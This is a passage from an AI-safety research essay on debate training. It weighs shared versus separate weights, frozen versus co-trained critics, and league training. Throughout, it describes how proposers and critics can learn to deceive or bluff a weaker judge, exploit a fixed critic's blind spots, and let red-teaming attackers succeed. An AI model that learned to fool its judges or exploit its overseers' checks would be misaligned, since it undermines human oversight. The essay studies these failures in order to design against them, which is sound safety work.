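Another possible explanation is the reward. A correct solution that scores below average gets −1, whereas a wrong solution that scores 0.1 above average gets only −0.1. The helpful role can therefore receive a smaller penalty for a wrong but slightly convincing solution than for a correct but unconvincing one, which might reduce its accuracy even with its own weights. Training a helpful prover alone on the same reward would help separate the two explanations.

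Kirchner and colleagues instead trained new sneaky provers alone, with their own weights, to find out why the sneaky role in the shared runs took longer each round to fool the verifier. The verifier might have been improving, or sharing weights with the helpful role might have been holding the sneaky one back. They tried three rewards: the original, a version that gave a fixed penalty whenever a solution's correctness didn't match the role, and the verifier's score alone. In the versions with a sneaky role, an attack counted as successful when at least 95% of the solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones.

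The separate provers also took longer to fool verifiers from later rounds, so the verifiers had improved. Larger verifiers were harder to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack succeeded after the initial round within 8,000 training steps. With a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4. These results don't show whether separation made the helpful prover more accurate or more honest.

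### Comparisons of shared and separate weights

La Malfa and colleagues made the closest comparison, again in red-teaming. They compared Self-RedTeam, in which one fully trained model plays both attacker and defender, with a version that gives each role its own adapter on a frozen base. Averaged over five tests, harmful prompts succeeded against the trained defenders at these rates:

| Size of Qwen2.5 model | Before training | Shared weights | Separate adapters |
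|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45% | 39% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| 14 billion | 35% | 26% | 28% |

Separate adapters were clearly better for the smallest model, winning on all five tests. At 7 billion parameters they won two, lost two and tied one, and at 14 billion they won only one. If sharing weights causes serious interference, it doesn't seem to hurt the larger models much.

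The two versions also differ in that Self-RedTeam updates every weight, while the separate version updates only the adapters. Updating every weight may have damaged the 3-billion-parameter model. Its average accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1%, but only to 73.8% with adapters. Training one adapter for both roles would show how much of the difference comes from separation.

Separation made a clearer difference to the attackers. Against the original 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, attackers with their own adapters succeeded 35% and 24% of the time, compared with 18% and 9% for attackers that shared the defender's weights. In debate, a stronger critic would challenge wrong answers more effectively, but it might also be better at bluffing. Some of the gain may not carry over to debate, where designers often have to limit the critic's words, because the separate attackers wrote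 much longer prompts. At the smallest model size, their prompts averaged 233 tokens instead of 59.

Paulus and colleagues report another comparison with Self-RedTeam, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their closest variant used a similar learning algorithm but trained separate models. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 14.9% of the time against this variant and 16.8% against Self-RedTeam. On adversarial prompts from another set, WildJailbreak, the rates were 22.3% and 41.1%. The variant also changed the attacker's reward so that the game was no longer zero-sum, so separating the models may not explain the lower rates. Their best version, which also had separate models but learned from comparisons between pairs of responses, reduced the HarmBench rate to 4.7%. On that test, changing how the models learned made a bigger difference than separating them.

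Habits may also have spread between roles in Self-RedTeam, though in the opposite direction from the one that worries debate researchers. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that the Llama attacker sometimes refused to write attacks, apparently because safety training had carried over to its role through the shared weights. Qwen attackers almost never refused.

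Separate weights don't by themselves stop the attacker from refusing to attack. Paulus and colleagues also found that Llama refused. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) found the same in *MAGIC*, which uses separate models because they expect the two roles' gradients to conflict. They had to train the attacker on written examples before it would attack. The refusals may therefore come from the starting model. Training still seems to affect them, since one Self-RedTeam checkpoint refused while another with the same random seed for its prompts did not.

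Experiments with cooperating roles avoid some of these complications. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compares one shared adapter with two separate ones on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. One role searches for information and the other writes the answer. The shared adapter did slightly better early in training, but the separate ones overtook it and their lead kept growing. This may be because the roles need the same general skills at first and different ones later.

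Zeng, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, found a different reason why sharing weights can look worse. Their training averaged over all the tokens a shared model produced, which determined how much each role contributed to the update. The roles that solved the problems learned slowly. When they adjusted those contributions, the shared model learned as fast as separate models and reached the same peak, though both declined afterwards.

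The same adjustment could reduce interference in debate. If the proposer contributes a share w of the update, the earlier formula becomes

gain ≈ η(w|gA|² + (1 − w)gA·gB)

With gradients of length 1 and a cosine of −0.6, raising w from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the proposer's gain from 0.2 to 0.68. The critic would learn more slowly, but the model would need only one set of weights.

None of these comparisons tests debate. The red-teaming results concern refusals and harmful answers, and in the cooperative experiments both roles benefit from a correct answer. These results make it plausible that separate weights would produce more specialised debaters and a stronger critic, but they don't show that a proposer with its own weights would be more honest.

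### Who decides which model is honest?

A more ambitious design would have one model always defend true answers and the other always defend false ones. Developers would deploy only the first model, which, unlike a proposer that chooses its own answer, would never have to defend a false answer.

The difficulty is that someone has to know which answer is true before the debate begins. Kirchner and colleagues could reward correct and incorrect solutions differently because their maths problems came with reference answers. They acknowledge that their method is less suited to domains without such answers. They suggest, but did not test, that training on labelled questions might carry over to unlabelled ones.

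*ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses labels differently. It trains two separate models, an actor that answers questions and a critic that gives the actor feedback, on whether their discussion ends in the correct answer. This gives the critic no incentive to attack a correct answer, but only because the training data includes the correct answers.

The judge could supply the labels instead, but then the supposedly honest model would be trained on the judge's mistakes. If the judge labels 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, the model will be trained to defend a false answer on the other 200. Those are likely to include the questions where false answers look most convincing and the judge most needs help.

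Correct labels wouldn't guarantee honesty either. A model that always defends the true answer can still invent a quotation to support it, and if the quotation persuades the judge, training makes the model more likely to invent others. Separate weights would not remove this incentive, because it comes from the proposer's own reward.

Kirchner and colleagues also found that a prover can learn to mislead without sharing weights with a liar. In one set of runs, the prover had no assigned role and its reward was the verifier's score. They trained it until its accuracy fell below 20%, then used its solutions to train the next verifier. Better verifiers protected the prover's accuracy. In later rounds it generally took longer to collapse, and some verifiers withstood 8,000 steps of training against them.

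### Two heads on one model

Some debate researchers have proposed sharing more between the debaters. They worry that an honest debater may fail to expose a lie because it doesn't know what its opponent knows. Identical weights don't guarantee that two copies of a model know the same things, though arguments for debate sometimes assume they do. Two copies racing to solve different puzzles will each work on their own puzzle and learn little about the other's. Debaters might likewise study their own side of the question and neglect the other.

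Under the proposal, the two debaters would share both weights and activations, which are the intermediate results a network computes as it processes text. A single network would work on the question, and two output heads would turn its results into opposing arguments. Alternatively, the model could use one head twice with different instructions. If the dishonest debater had worked out where its argument was weak, the honest debater could use that information too.

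Giving the debaters separate heads on a shared network would give up much of the protection that separate weights offer. Both sides' rewards would still train the shared network, where the interference formula would apply. Developers could delete the dishonest head after training, but not the changes it had caused in the rest of the network. Sharing knowledge would also be harder with models that reason at length in private text, because much of a debater's knowledge may be in its notes. Each debater would have to read the other's notes, or both would have to work from the same ones.

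Shared knowledge also doesn't help when neither debater can find the flaw. In the prime-number example, the dishonest debater doesn't know the factor either, so access to its computations would not help the honest one.

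## Can the adversary stay frozen while the other debater learns?

A frozen critic still reads each new solution and writes a fresh critique of it, but its weights never change. Freezing removes the part of debate training that causes most concern, because no model is rewarded for attacking a true answer. It also removes the pressure of an opponent that keeps improving. Two groups have looked at frozen critics in debate and reached opposite conclusions, and neither has published a full training comparison.

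A frozen critic may attack true answers because its prompt tells it to, but winning doesn't make it more likely to do so again. An instruction to be honest might also last longer in a frozen critic, since there is no training to override it, as training did with the "Honest Broker" prompt. But freezing the critic, like using separate weights, doesn't remove the proposer's incentive to mislead the judge.

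Training is also simpler when only one debater learns. With two learners, a solution that used to win can start losing because the critic has changed. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its single-player value to keep debate stable.

### How a fixed critic fails

If neither the critic nor the judge changes, together they amount to a fixed scoring rule. Write J(x, c) for the judge's confidence in solution x after reading critique c. Against a frozen critic, the proposer's best solution is the one with the highest average score over the critiques that this critic tends to write:

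max over x of the average of J(x, c)

Against a critic that always finds its most damaging critique, the best solution is the one that holds up in the worst case:

max over x of min over c of J(x, c)

A solution with a flaw that the frozen critic rarely notices can have a high average and a very low minimum. Suppose, with invented figures, that a proposer writes three sorts of solution, which win this often:

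| Solution | Against the frozen critic | Against a best-responding critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 70% |
| Wrong, with an arithmetic slip | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong, with a hidden assumption | 90% | 10% |

Training makes each sort more or less common depending on how often it wins against the frozen critic:

| Stage | Correct | Slip | Hidden assumption | Wins against the frozen critic | Wins against a best-responding critic |
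|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 35% | 5% | 60% | 46% |
| Middle | 86% | 2% | 12% | 80% | 62% |
| Late | 27% | 0% | 73% | 87% | 26% |

At first the frozen critic works well. Solutions with arithmetic slips lose most of their debates and almost disappear, and accuracy rises from 60% to 86%. But solutions with hidden assumptions win slightly more often than correct ones and gradually replace them, so accuracy falls to 27% while the win rate keeps rising. A best-responding critic would have reversed most of the verdicts that favoured solutions with hidden assumptions.

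Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training process prevents this. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in the Game of 24, where the player combines numbers to make 24. The model learned by following the gradient of a critic, a network that scored the model's answers. With the critic frozen, its score for the training batch rose from about 3 to over 80 while the true success rate fell from 78% to zero, and using a better frozen critic didn't prevent the collapse.

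Debate would probably fail more slowly, because the proposer has to find the critic's blind spots by trial and error instead of following a gradient straight to them. A debating critic also responds to the particular solution, so it may catch a mistake it has never seen before.

### Selecting samples instead of training

Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection, which keeps the best-scoring of several sampled outputs, as a substitute for training. Choosing from more samples stands in for more training, and the experimenters can set the amount separately for each debater. For each question, the procedure was:

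1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution.
2. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B in the main runs, read each solution with one of its critiques and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. The probability it gave to "yes" was the proposer's score.
3. For each solution, the critic kept the most damaging of m randomly drawn critiques. The expected score after this choice became the solution's value.
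4. The proposer kept the solution with the highest value out of n randomly drawn solutions.
5. Proposer accuracy was the probability that this solution was correct.

They could calculate the last three steps exactly. If N solutions have ranks from 1 (worst) to N (best), the best of n draws has rank r with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top solution has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% for a single draw. The same formula with the ranking reversed gives the critic's choice. Setting m to 1 leaves the critic unoptimised, as if frozen, and setting it to 10 imitates a trained critic.

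The main experiments used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming problems), miniF2F-LEAN (proofs that the program Lean can check) and ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about finding the rule that transforms a set of coloured grids). Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet got right between 5% and 60% of the time, so there was room to improve.

Without a critic, selecting solutions for the judge's approval lowered accuracy on the programming problems but raised it by about 20 percentage points on the ARC puzzles. Adding an unoptimised critic reduced judge hacking on the programming and Lean problems, where the proposer won less often but was right more often. Optimising the critic then made almost no difference to accuracy in any of the three domains. Adding a rebuttal helped on the programming problems and ARC puzzles but hurt on Lean, and optimising the rebuttal also made little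 difference.

The overall pattern was similar with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen with less filtering. Arcadia Alignment also checked whether debate helped only because it used more text. Giving the proposer an equivalent amount of extra thinking worked less well than debate on the programming problems and ARC puzzles, but better on Lean.

### Why the experiment could have missed an effect

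Arcadia Alignment call this a null result but say it doesn't settle whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. Their method has trouble detecting small benefits at every level of optimisation. When the proposer chooses from only a few solutions, even a perfect critic can't help much. For example, if 30% of solutions are correct, two draws include a correct one only 51% of the time. A lightly optimised critic barely changes how the solutions rank. A heavily optimised critic can change the ranking more, but the estimate is noisier because it depends on a few extreme critiques out of 50.

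On the programming problems with a rebuttal, optimising the critic seemed to help slightly when the proposer was also strongly optimised, but the effect was too small to distinguish from noise. Rebuttals had also brought accuracy close to its ceiling on some tasks, which left little room for a better critic to improve it.

The effect of optimising the critic also varied between questions, which the averages don't show. Optimisation helped on five of the ten programming problems, mostly because the stronger critiques included a worked counterexample. It lowered accuracy on another problem, where even the optimised critic couldn't find a counterexample.

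One of the five problems asks for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single worked example. The judge gave this wrong solution a 59% chance of being correct after a critique that tried several small cases without finding a failure, and a 0% chance after another critique. If these were the only two critiques, the solution would score about 0.30 on average with one critique drawn at random, and about 0.15 with the more damaging of two draws.

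The more damaging critique considered a centre with two neighbours, for which the formula gives 6 moves. The critic said the right answer was 4, but it is 5, because the first move reaches one neighbour and getting from there to the other takes four more moves on average. The critic was right that the formula fails in this case, but the calculation that convinced the judge was wrong. Selecting the most damaging critique can therefore favour confident mistakes as well as real counterexamples.

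### One sentence from Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues report contrary evidence from actual training, but only in one sentence of a short section on techniques that didn't work. They found that preliminary debate runs that allowed draws or used frozen critics performed about as well as the single-player baseline or worse, and concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer is "essential".

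They report no accuracy figures for these runs and don't say how many there were or how long they lasted. They describe the critics only as API models, so the critics may have been weaker or stronger than the proposer. It's also unclear whether "similar" refers to the peak in accuracy, the later decline or both. The finding is a good reason to doubt that just any frozen critic will work, but it doesn't show that every frozen critic will fail.

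In their main debate runs, Kenton and colleagues matched proposers against critics saved slightly earlier or later in the same run, which gives some indirect evidence about how long the critic needs to keep learning. Later critics were harder to beat during roughly the first quarter of training, but showed no consistent improvement after that. The proposer also seemed to stop improving after about 40% of the run.

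A critic frozen after that first quarter might therefore have worked as well as one that kept training, but Kenton and colleagues don't report testing this. These matches paired debaters from points in training no more than 5% of the run apart, so slow changes in the critic that kept the proposer from exploiting it could have gone undetected.

### What could reconcile the two results

Both results could be right if frozen critics work at first and fail later. In the invented example, the frozen critic is very useful at the middle stage but worse than useless by the late stage, so an experiment's result would depend on when it stopped. Best-of-N selection may stop well before a long training run would. Arcadia Alignment argue that their selection was strong enough to be informative, because win rates rose by more than 20 points and accuracy sometimes fell through judge hacking. But the drops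 in accuracy show that selection can exploit a judge working alone, which is probably easier than exploiting a judge and critic together.

Selection also can't produce an answer that isn't in the pool. If a misleading trick appears in one solution out of 10,000, a pool of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of containing it. In training, by contrast, each success can make the trick more common.

A proposer that learns to impress the judge on one algebra problem can also use the same approach on thousands of others, but best-of-N starts afresh with every question. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their data, rewards from the judge transferred to new problems better than rewards from the answer checker did. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses may be much the same across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If a frozen critic's weaknesses are also similar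 across questions, training would find them faster than best-of-N results suggest.

The unoptimised critic in the best-of-N experiment also had an advantage that a frozen critic might not have in training. Each solution's value was its average score over 50 critiques, which reduced the effect of any one bad critique. In Kenton and colleagues' training procedure, each sampled solution received just one critique. In a follow-up analysis posted in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's article, averaging over more critiques had a large effect, while choosing the most damaging critique had very little effect except on programming problems with a rebuttal. A frozen critic might therefore do better in training if it wrote several critiques of each solution, though this would take more compute.

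The critics may also have differed in quality. Arcadia Alignment used the same model as proposer and critic, but turned off the critic's private reasoning to save money. The critic often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, by which time the judge had reason to distrust it. Picking the best of such critiques may be weak evidence about training a critic that can think before it writes. Elasky and colleagues recommend that, before using debate to supply rewards, researchers check whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Neither group reports that check for its frozen critics.

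A training experiment could separate these explanations. Every run would start with the same proposer, judge, maths problems and word limits, and the critic would have its own weights. The runs would differ only in the critic:

- no critic
- a frozen copy of the starting model
- the same copy, trained alongside the proposer
- a critic taken from a successful co-trained run and then frozen

The proposer should receive the same number of updates and sampled solutions in every condition, and training should continue well past the point where accuracy peaks when training without a critic. Each condition would need several random seeds. The experimenters would measure accuracy against hidden reference answers and test each proposer against a newly trained critic.

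If the frozen copy of the starting model stayed as effective as the co-trained critic, the critic would not need continued training, at least for that task. If that copy failed but the frozen critic from the successful run stayed effective, the critic would need to be trained well beforehand but not constantly updated. If both frozen critics failed late in training, the critic would have to keep adapting. Repeating the frozen runs with one critique per solution and then with sixteen would show how much averaging over critiques matters.

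### When an outside check keeps the critic honest

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared static and co-trained critics in training experiments, though not in a debate. A generator writes a biography or a program, and the critic names one fact that is probably false or one test that the program will probably fail. An external validator then checks the claim, using Wikipedia for biographies and a reference program for code. If the error is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If it isn't, the rewards are reversed. The critic therefore gains nothing from a false accusation unless the validator makes a mistake.

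For eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-4B, the results were:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Static critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Co-trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

The static critic led to a higher share of correct facts than the co-trained critic, but the difference was small. Across three runs with the co-trained critic, that share had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, and Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs for the static critic. They regard the static critic's score as superficial because the generator achieved it partly by writing fewer facts, whereas the co-trained critic led to more correct facts than the original model produced. Which result is better depends on how much a reader values extra information compared with avoiding errors.

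The validator's checks give better evidence that the generator had adapted to the static critic. As training went on, about 81% of the facts that the static critic challenged were true, compared with about 60% for the co-trained critic. This share naturally rises somewhat when the generator makes fewer mistakes, and the biographies from the co-trained run contained more errors than those from the static run, so part of the gap may reflect how many errors there were to find.

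The code experiment avoids that problem. Over three rounds, the share of the static critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the co-trained critic's share stayed above 39%, even though its generator ended up more accurate. The static critic's tests had become minor variations on earlier ones, and the generator could avoid them by simplifying its programs without fixing the bugs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the static critic and to 93.3% with the co-trained one, so the two critics' results differ by only two problems.

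These results support the idea that a fixed critic becomes less useful as the generator learns. They don't show that co-training would help as much in debate, where nobody checks the critic's claims and a critic can learn to bluff, not only to find errors. Freezing the critic would prevent it from learning to exploit the judge, which the co-trained critic did in Kenton and colleagues' experiments when it had no word limit.

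### Fixed opponents in games

Games need no judge, because the rules decide who wins. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. They compared self-play with training against three fixed opponents: a program that moved at random, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. They mainly wanted to know whether playing games would also improve the models' mathematics and general reasoning.

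| Training step | Wins by the Gemini-trained model against Gemini | Wins by the self-play model against its version from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate against Gemini as exploitation of a static opponent. But a model that was really getting better at the games would also beat Gemini more often, so the win rate alone doesn't establish exploitation. Under self-play, two nearly identical players should each win about half the time, so the steady win rate there isn't evidence of learning.

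The results on other tasks are more informative. Training against Mistral or Gemini helped at first, then levelled off, and improved reasoning less than self-play did. Training against random moves made performance collapse. This suggests that a changing opponent teaches more general skills, at least in these games. It doesn't show that a fixed critic would make answers in debate less accurate. The concern in debate is that a trick will make a wrong answer win, while a narrow trick that wins a game can be legal play.

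### Refreshing the critic from time to time

A developer can also freeze the critic for a few hundred updates, train it against the proposer's latest solutions, and then freeze it again. The proposer has a stable target while the critic is frozen, and each round of training can fix weaknesses in the critic. In the Game of 24 experiment, the model exploited every frozen critic within a few hundred updates unless the critic was trained further on the model's own outputs.

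Other projects already alternate this way. OpenAI's prover-verifier experiments kept the verifier fixed within each round and trained a new one between rounds. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) alternates for three rounds between training a critic and training the model that uses its feedback. That critic is rewarded for valid feedback that the other model adopts, so it has less incentive to bluff than a critic in a debate.

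If the developer retrains a debate critic by rewarding it for winning, the critic again learns to attack true answers. Keeping its weights separate from the proposer's would confine the direct effect to the critic. The developer could avoid adversarial training by using a newer model or a different prompt for the critic, but neither would necessarily target the proposer's current mistakes. If an outside check can confirm errors, as in RLAC, the developer could instead train the critic on those errors.

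To decide when a refresh is due, the developer could save a copy of the proposer, train a temporary critic against it, and compare the proposer's win rates against the frozen and temporary critics. In the invented example, the proposer's win rate against the frozen critic exceeds its win rate against a best-responding critic by 14 points at the start, 18 in the middle and 61 at the end. Measuring this gap requires no reference answers. But a temporary critic can widen the gap by fooling the judge, so the developer would need to examine some of the debates before concluding that the proposer had found a blind spot.

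A refreshed critic that trains only on the proposer's latest solutions may also lose skills it no longer practices, as Irving and colleagues warned about self-play. Keeping some older critics in use would make this less likely.

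## What would a league of past and specialised adversaries add?

A league keeps older opponents in use, together with exploiters, and draws the opponent for each match from the whole collection. The best-known league trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy video game StarCraft II, and made it stronger and less likely to lose its ability to beat earlier opponents. In debate, unlike in StarCraft, a critic can win by fooling the judge. Because a league arranges the most matches against the critics that win most often, a debate league could favour critics that are good at fooling the judge.

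### How self-play can go in circles

Suppose each debater has 150 words and can use them in one of three ways. A plain debater spends them all on its own case, a bluffer invents quotations, and a checker spends most of them testing the other side's quotations. The bluffer usually beats the plain debater, who checks nothing. The checker beats the bluffer, but loses to the plain debater because it has few words left for a case of its own. With invented figures, each row's debater beats each column's this often:

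| | Plain | Bluffer | Checker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Bluffer | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Checker | 20% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Selective checker | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Leaving the last row aside for now, if both copies of a model argue plainly, training favours bluffing, which wins 80% of the time. Once both copies bluff, it favours checking, and once both check, it favours plain argument again. The model is back where it began, although each version beat the previous one 80% of the time. A developer who only compared each version with its predecessor would think the model was steadily improving.

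The selective checker, which tests only the quotations that look suspicious, is the best of the four strategies overall. Self-play can fail to select it, because against a plain opponent bluffing wins 80% of debates and selective checking only 65%. Against an even mixture of the three older strategies, bluffing wins 50% and selective checking still wins 65%. Training against past opponents therefore favours strategies that work against a range of opponents.

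This helps only if such a strategy exists. Without the selective checker, a debater at this game's equilibrium uses the other three strategies equally often, and so bluffs in a third of all debates. A league can stop a debater from cycling between strategies, but it can't make honesty the best strategy if the game itself doesn't.

A debater can also forget a skill without going through a full cycle of strategies. For example, once the proposer stops making a certain mistake, the critic may forget how to spot it for lack of practice.

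### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight, seeing only what their own units can see. Each player picks one of three races with different units and buildings. Many strategies beat some opponents and lose to others, so self-play is prone to cycles. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a league of twelve networks that learned at the same time. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, and all twelve started from networks trained to imitate human games.

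Training repeats three steps:

1. Each learner draws an opponent, plays a game and updates its weights according to the result. Opponents from the stored collection do not learn.
2. From time to time, the training program freezes a copy of a learner and adds it to the collection. Nearly 900 copies accumulated over 44 days.
3. After contributing a copy, an exploiter may return to its starting weights. A main agent never does.

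The main agents are meant to beat every other player. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against stored players of every kind. The remaining 15% are against past main exploiters and older main agents they can no longer beat.

Main exploiters play against the main agents. An exploiter that wins less than 20% of its games plays some of them against older, easier versions of the main agents. When it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the program stores a copy and resets it. A single surprising attack is enough to expose a weakness for the main agent to fix, so a main exploiter doesn't have to play well in general.

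League exploiters play against the whole stored collection, looking for strategies that none of its members can beat. They add copies of themselves to the collection on similar terms, but then have only a 25% chance of being reset. Resets encourage variety, because an exploiter that continued from its last success might keep refining the same attack.

Most of the stored players are too weak to teach a main agent anything, so the league favours the ones that still cause trouble. If w is the learner's win rate against an opponent, the chance of drawing opponent B is

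P(B) = (1 − w_B)^p / Σ (1 − w_C)^p

where the sum runs over all the candidates C. Suppose p = 2 and the learner wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games against three opponents. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the opponents get about 1%, 28% and 71% of the matches. Setting p to 0 would give them equal shares, and a very high p would give almost every match to the hardest one. The rule therefore moves training from the average case towards the worst case, which is the same difference that separates a frozen critic from a best-responding one.

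Giving more matches to harder opponents matters most when an exploit is rare. Suppose a main agent wins 90% of its games against each of 99 ordinary opponents but only 10% against one exploiter. If opponents were drawn evenly, the exploiter would get 1% of the matches and have little effect on the agent's training. If each opponent is instead weighted by the square of the agent's loss rate against it (p = 2), the exploiter gets 45%.

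A struggling learner may gain little from opponents that nearly always beat it. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the league instead uses the weight w(1 − w), which is largest for evenly matched opponents. In the earlier example, the shares become 18%, 50% and 32%.

### What the exploiters and past opponents contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in shorter runs with one map and one race. With only main agents in the league, the main agent reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Under their rating formula, the strongest version would beat the weakest about two times in three.

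They also compared ways of choosing opponents when the league had no exploiters:

| Opponents | Elo rating | Worst win rate against any past version, averaged over training |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half hard past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced almost as high a rating as the mixture, but the agent typically lost more often than it won against at least one of its earlier versions. Practising only against past versions prevented this forgetting but made learning much slower. The mixture kept most of the benefits of both.

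The exploiters' contribution is a little harder to judge. The ratings came partly from games against early exploiters from the full league, so part of the gain may come from practice against that kind of player. The full run gives some separate evidence, because the main exploiters became less successful over time and the main agents did better against strategies held out of training. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players. But those games were against anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues note that they did not measure how AlphaStar would do against someone who played it repeatedly to find its weaknesses.

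The league's performance also depended on its members' starting policies. In the shorter runs, removing all human data cut the rating from 1,540 to 149. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found that AlphaStar's method could fail even with human data. They copied it for a single race, with one main agent and four exploiters, but generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used few types of unit.

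Han and colleagues therefore made the exploiters different from the outset. They trained copies of the starting network on separate groups of human games, each featuring a particular unit or strategy, and started some exploiters from these copies. The resulting agent won 35 of 36 games against four expert players, though they had made other changes too. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* similarly reports that exploiters with specific goals are much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's were.

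### The roles in debate

The main agent in a debate league would be the proposer that developers intend to deploy. The table shows one way to carry over the other roles when each learner has its own weights.

| League member | Opponents | Reward | Reset | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main proposer | Current and past critics of every kind | Judge's votes for its answer | Never | Deployed |
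| Main critic | Current and past proposers of every kind | Judge's votes against the answer | Never | Deleted |
| Critic exploiter | The current main proposer | Judge's votes against the answer | After each stored copy | Deleted |
| League exploiter | All stored proposers | Judge's votes against the answer | Sometimes | Deleted |
| Proposer exploiter | The current main critic | Judge's votes for an answer that differs from the main proposer's | After each stored copy | Deleted |

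Resetting an exploiter returns its weights to the starting model, while the frozen copy keeps its attack available for later matches. The exploiters could start with different specialities, following Han and colleagues. One might look for arithmetic mistakes, another for unstated assumptions and a third for misread questions. If they all started from the same model with the same prompt, they might keep rediscovering whichever attack is easiest to learn.

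The proposer exploiter looks for wrong answers that the main critic fails to expose, and the critic then trains on those answers. Without reference answers, training can't directly reward the exploiter for being wrong, but it can approximate this by requiring the exploiter to disagree with the main proposer. If the judge accepts both answers to a question with only one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong and the critic has missed an error. OpenAI's prover-verifier experiments similarly used past opponents, training each verifier on solutions from earlier provers.

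A league alone doesn't keep adversarial training out of the proposer's weights. AlphaStar's main agents spent at least 35% of their games on self-play, and a debate league that copied this would have one model arguing both sides. The design in the table avoids this because the main proposer never takes the critic's role.

### Winning by fooling the judge

In StarCraft, an exploiter that beats the main agent has exposed a real weakness in the main agent's play, however odd the winning strategy is. In debate, a critic trained as an exploiter can win by exposing a weakness in the judge instead, and the proposer may be able to do little about that except become more persuasive.

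AlphaStar's threshold for storing an exploiter, a 70% win rate, would make this worse. Suppose the proposer is right three times in four. A critic that won only when the answer was wrong would win at most 25% of debates, so no critic could reach the threshold honestly. To win 70%, it would have to defeat correct answers in at least 45% of all debates, or 60% of the correct answers.

The rule for choosing opponents has the same fault. Suppose 60% of the proposer's solutions are correct and the league contains two critics, one that finds errors and one that bluffs. With invented figures:

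| | Error-finder | Bluffer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's win rate with a correct solution | 90% | 20% |
| Proposer's win rate with a wrong solution | 10% | 10% |
| Proposer's overall win rate | 58% | 16% |
| Share of matches with p = 2 | 20% | 80% |

Being right raises the proposer's chance of winning by 80 percentage points against the error-finder but by only 10 against the bluffer. If the league drew the two equally often, being right would add 45 points on average. AlphaStar's rule cuts this to 24 because it gives four fifths of the matches to the bluffer, which gives the proposer less incentive to be right. Against the bluffer, the proposer might gain more by learning to sound confident or to answer false accusations in advance than by being right.

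League exploiters would be especially likely to learn to exploit the judge. They look for attacks that work on every stored proposer, and those proposers have different faults but the same judge. The easiest attack to find may therefore be one that works on the judge whatever the solution contains. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit, for example, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long critiques. Several exploiters could independently learn the same attack and fill the league with copies of it.

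A developer could choose critics by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones instead of by how often they win. The developer would need some problems with known answers, but only to arrange matches, not to reward the proposer. In the example, weighting each critic by the advantage it gives a correct solution would give the error-finder 89% of the matches and raise the average advantage to 72 points. The main risk is that a critic might find real errors in the problems with known answers and bluff on harder ones.

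Frequently resetting an exploiter to its starting weights might also help, because Kenton and colleagues' critic conceded less often as training went on. The exploiter might stay more honest than a critic trained for the whole run, but it could also learn to bluff faster when the reward favours bluffing from the start.

### Letting the judge learn too

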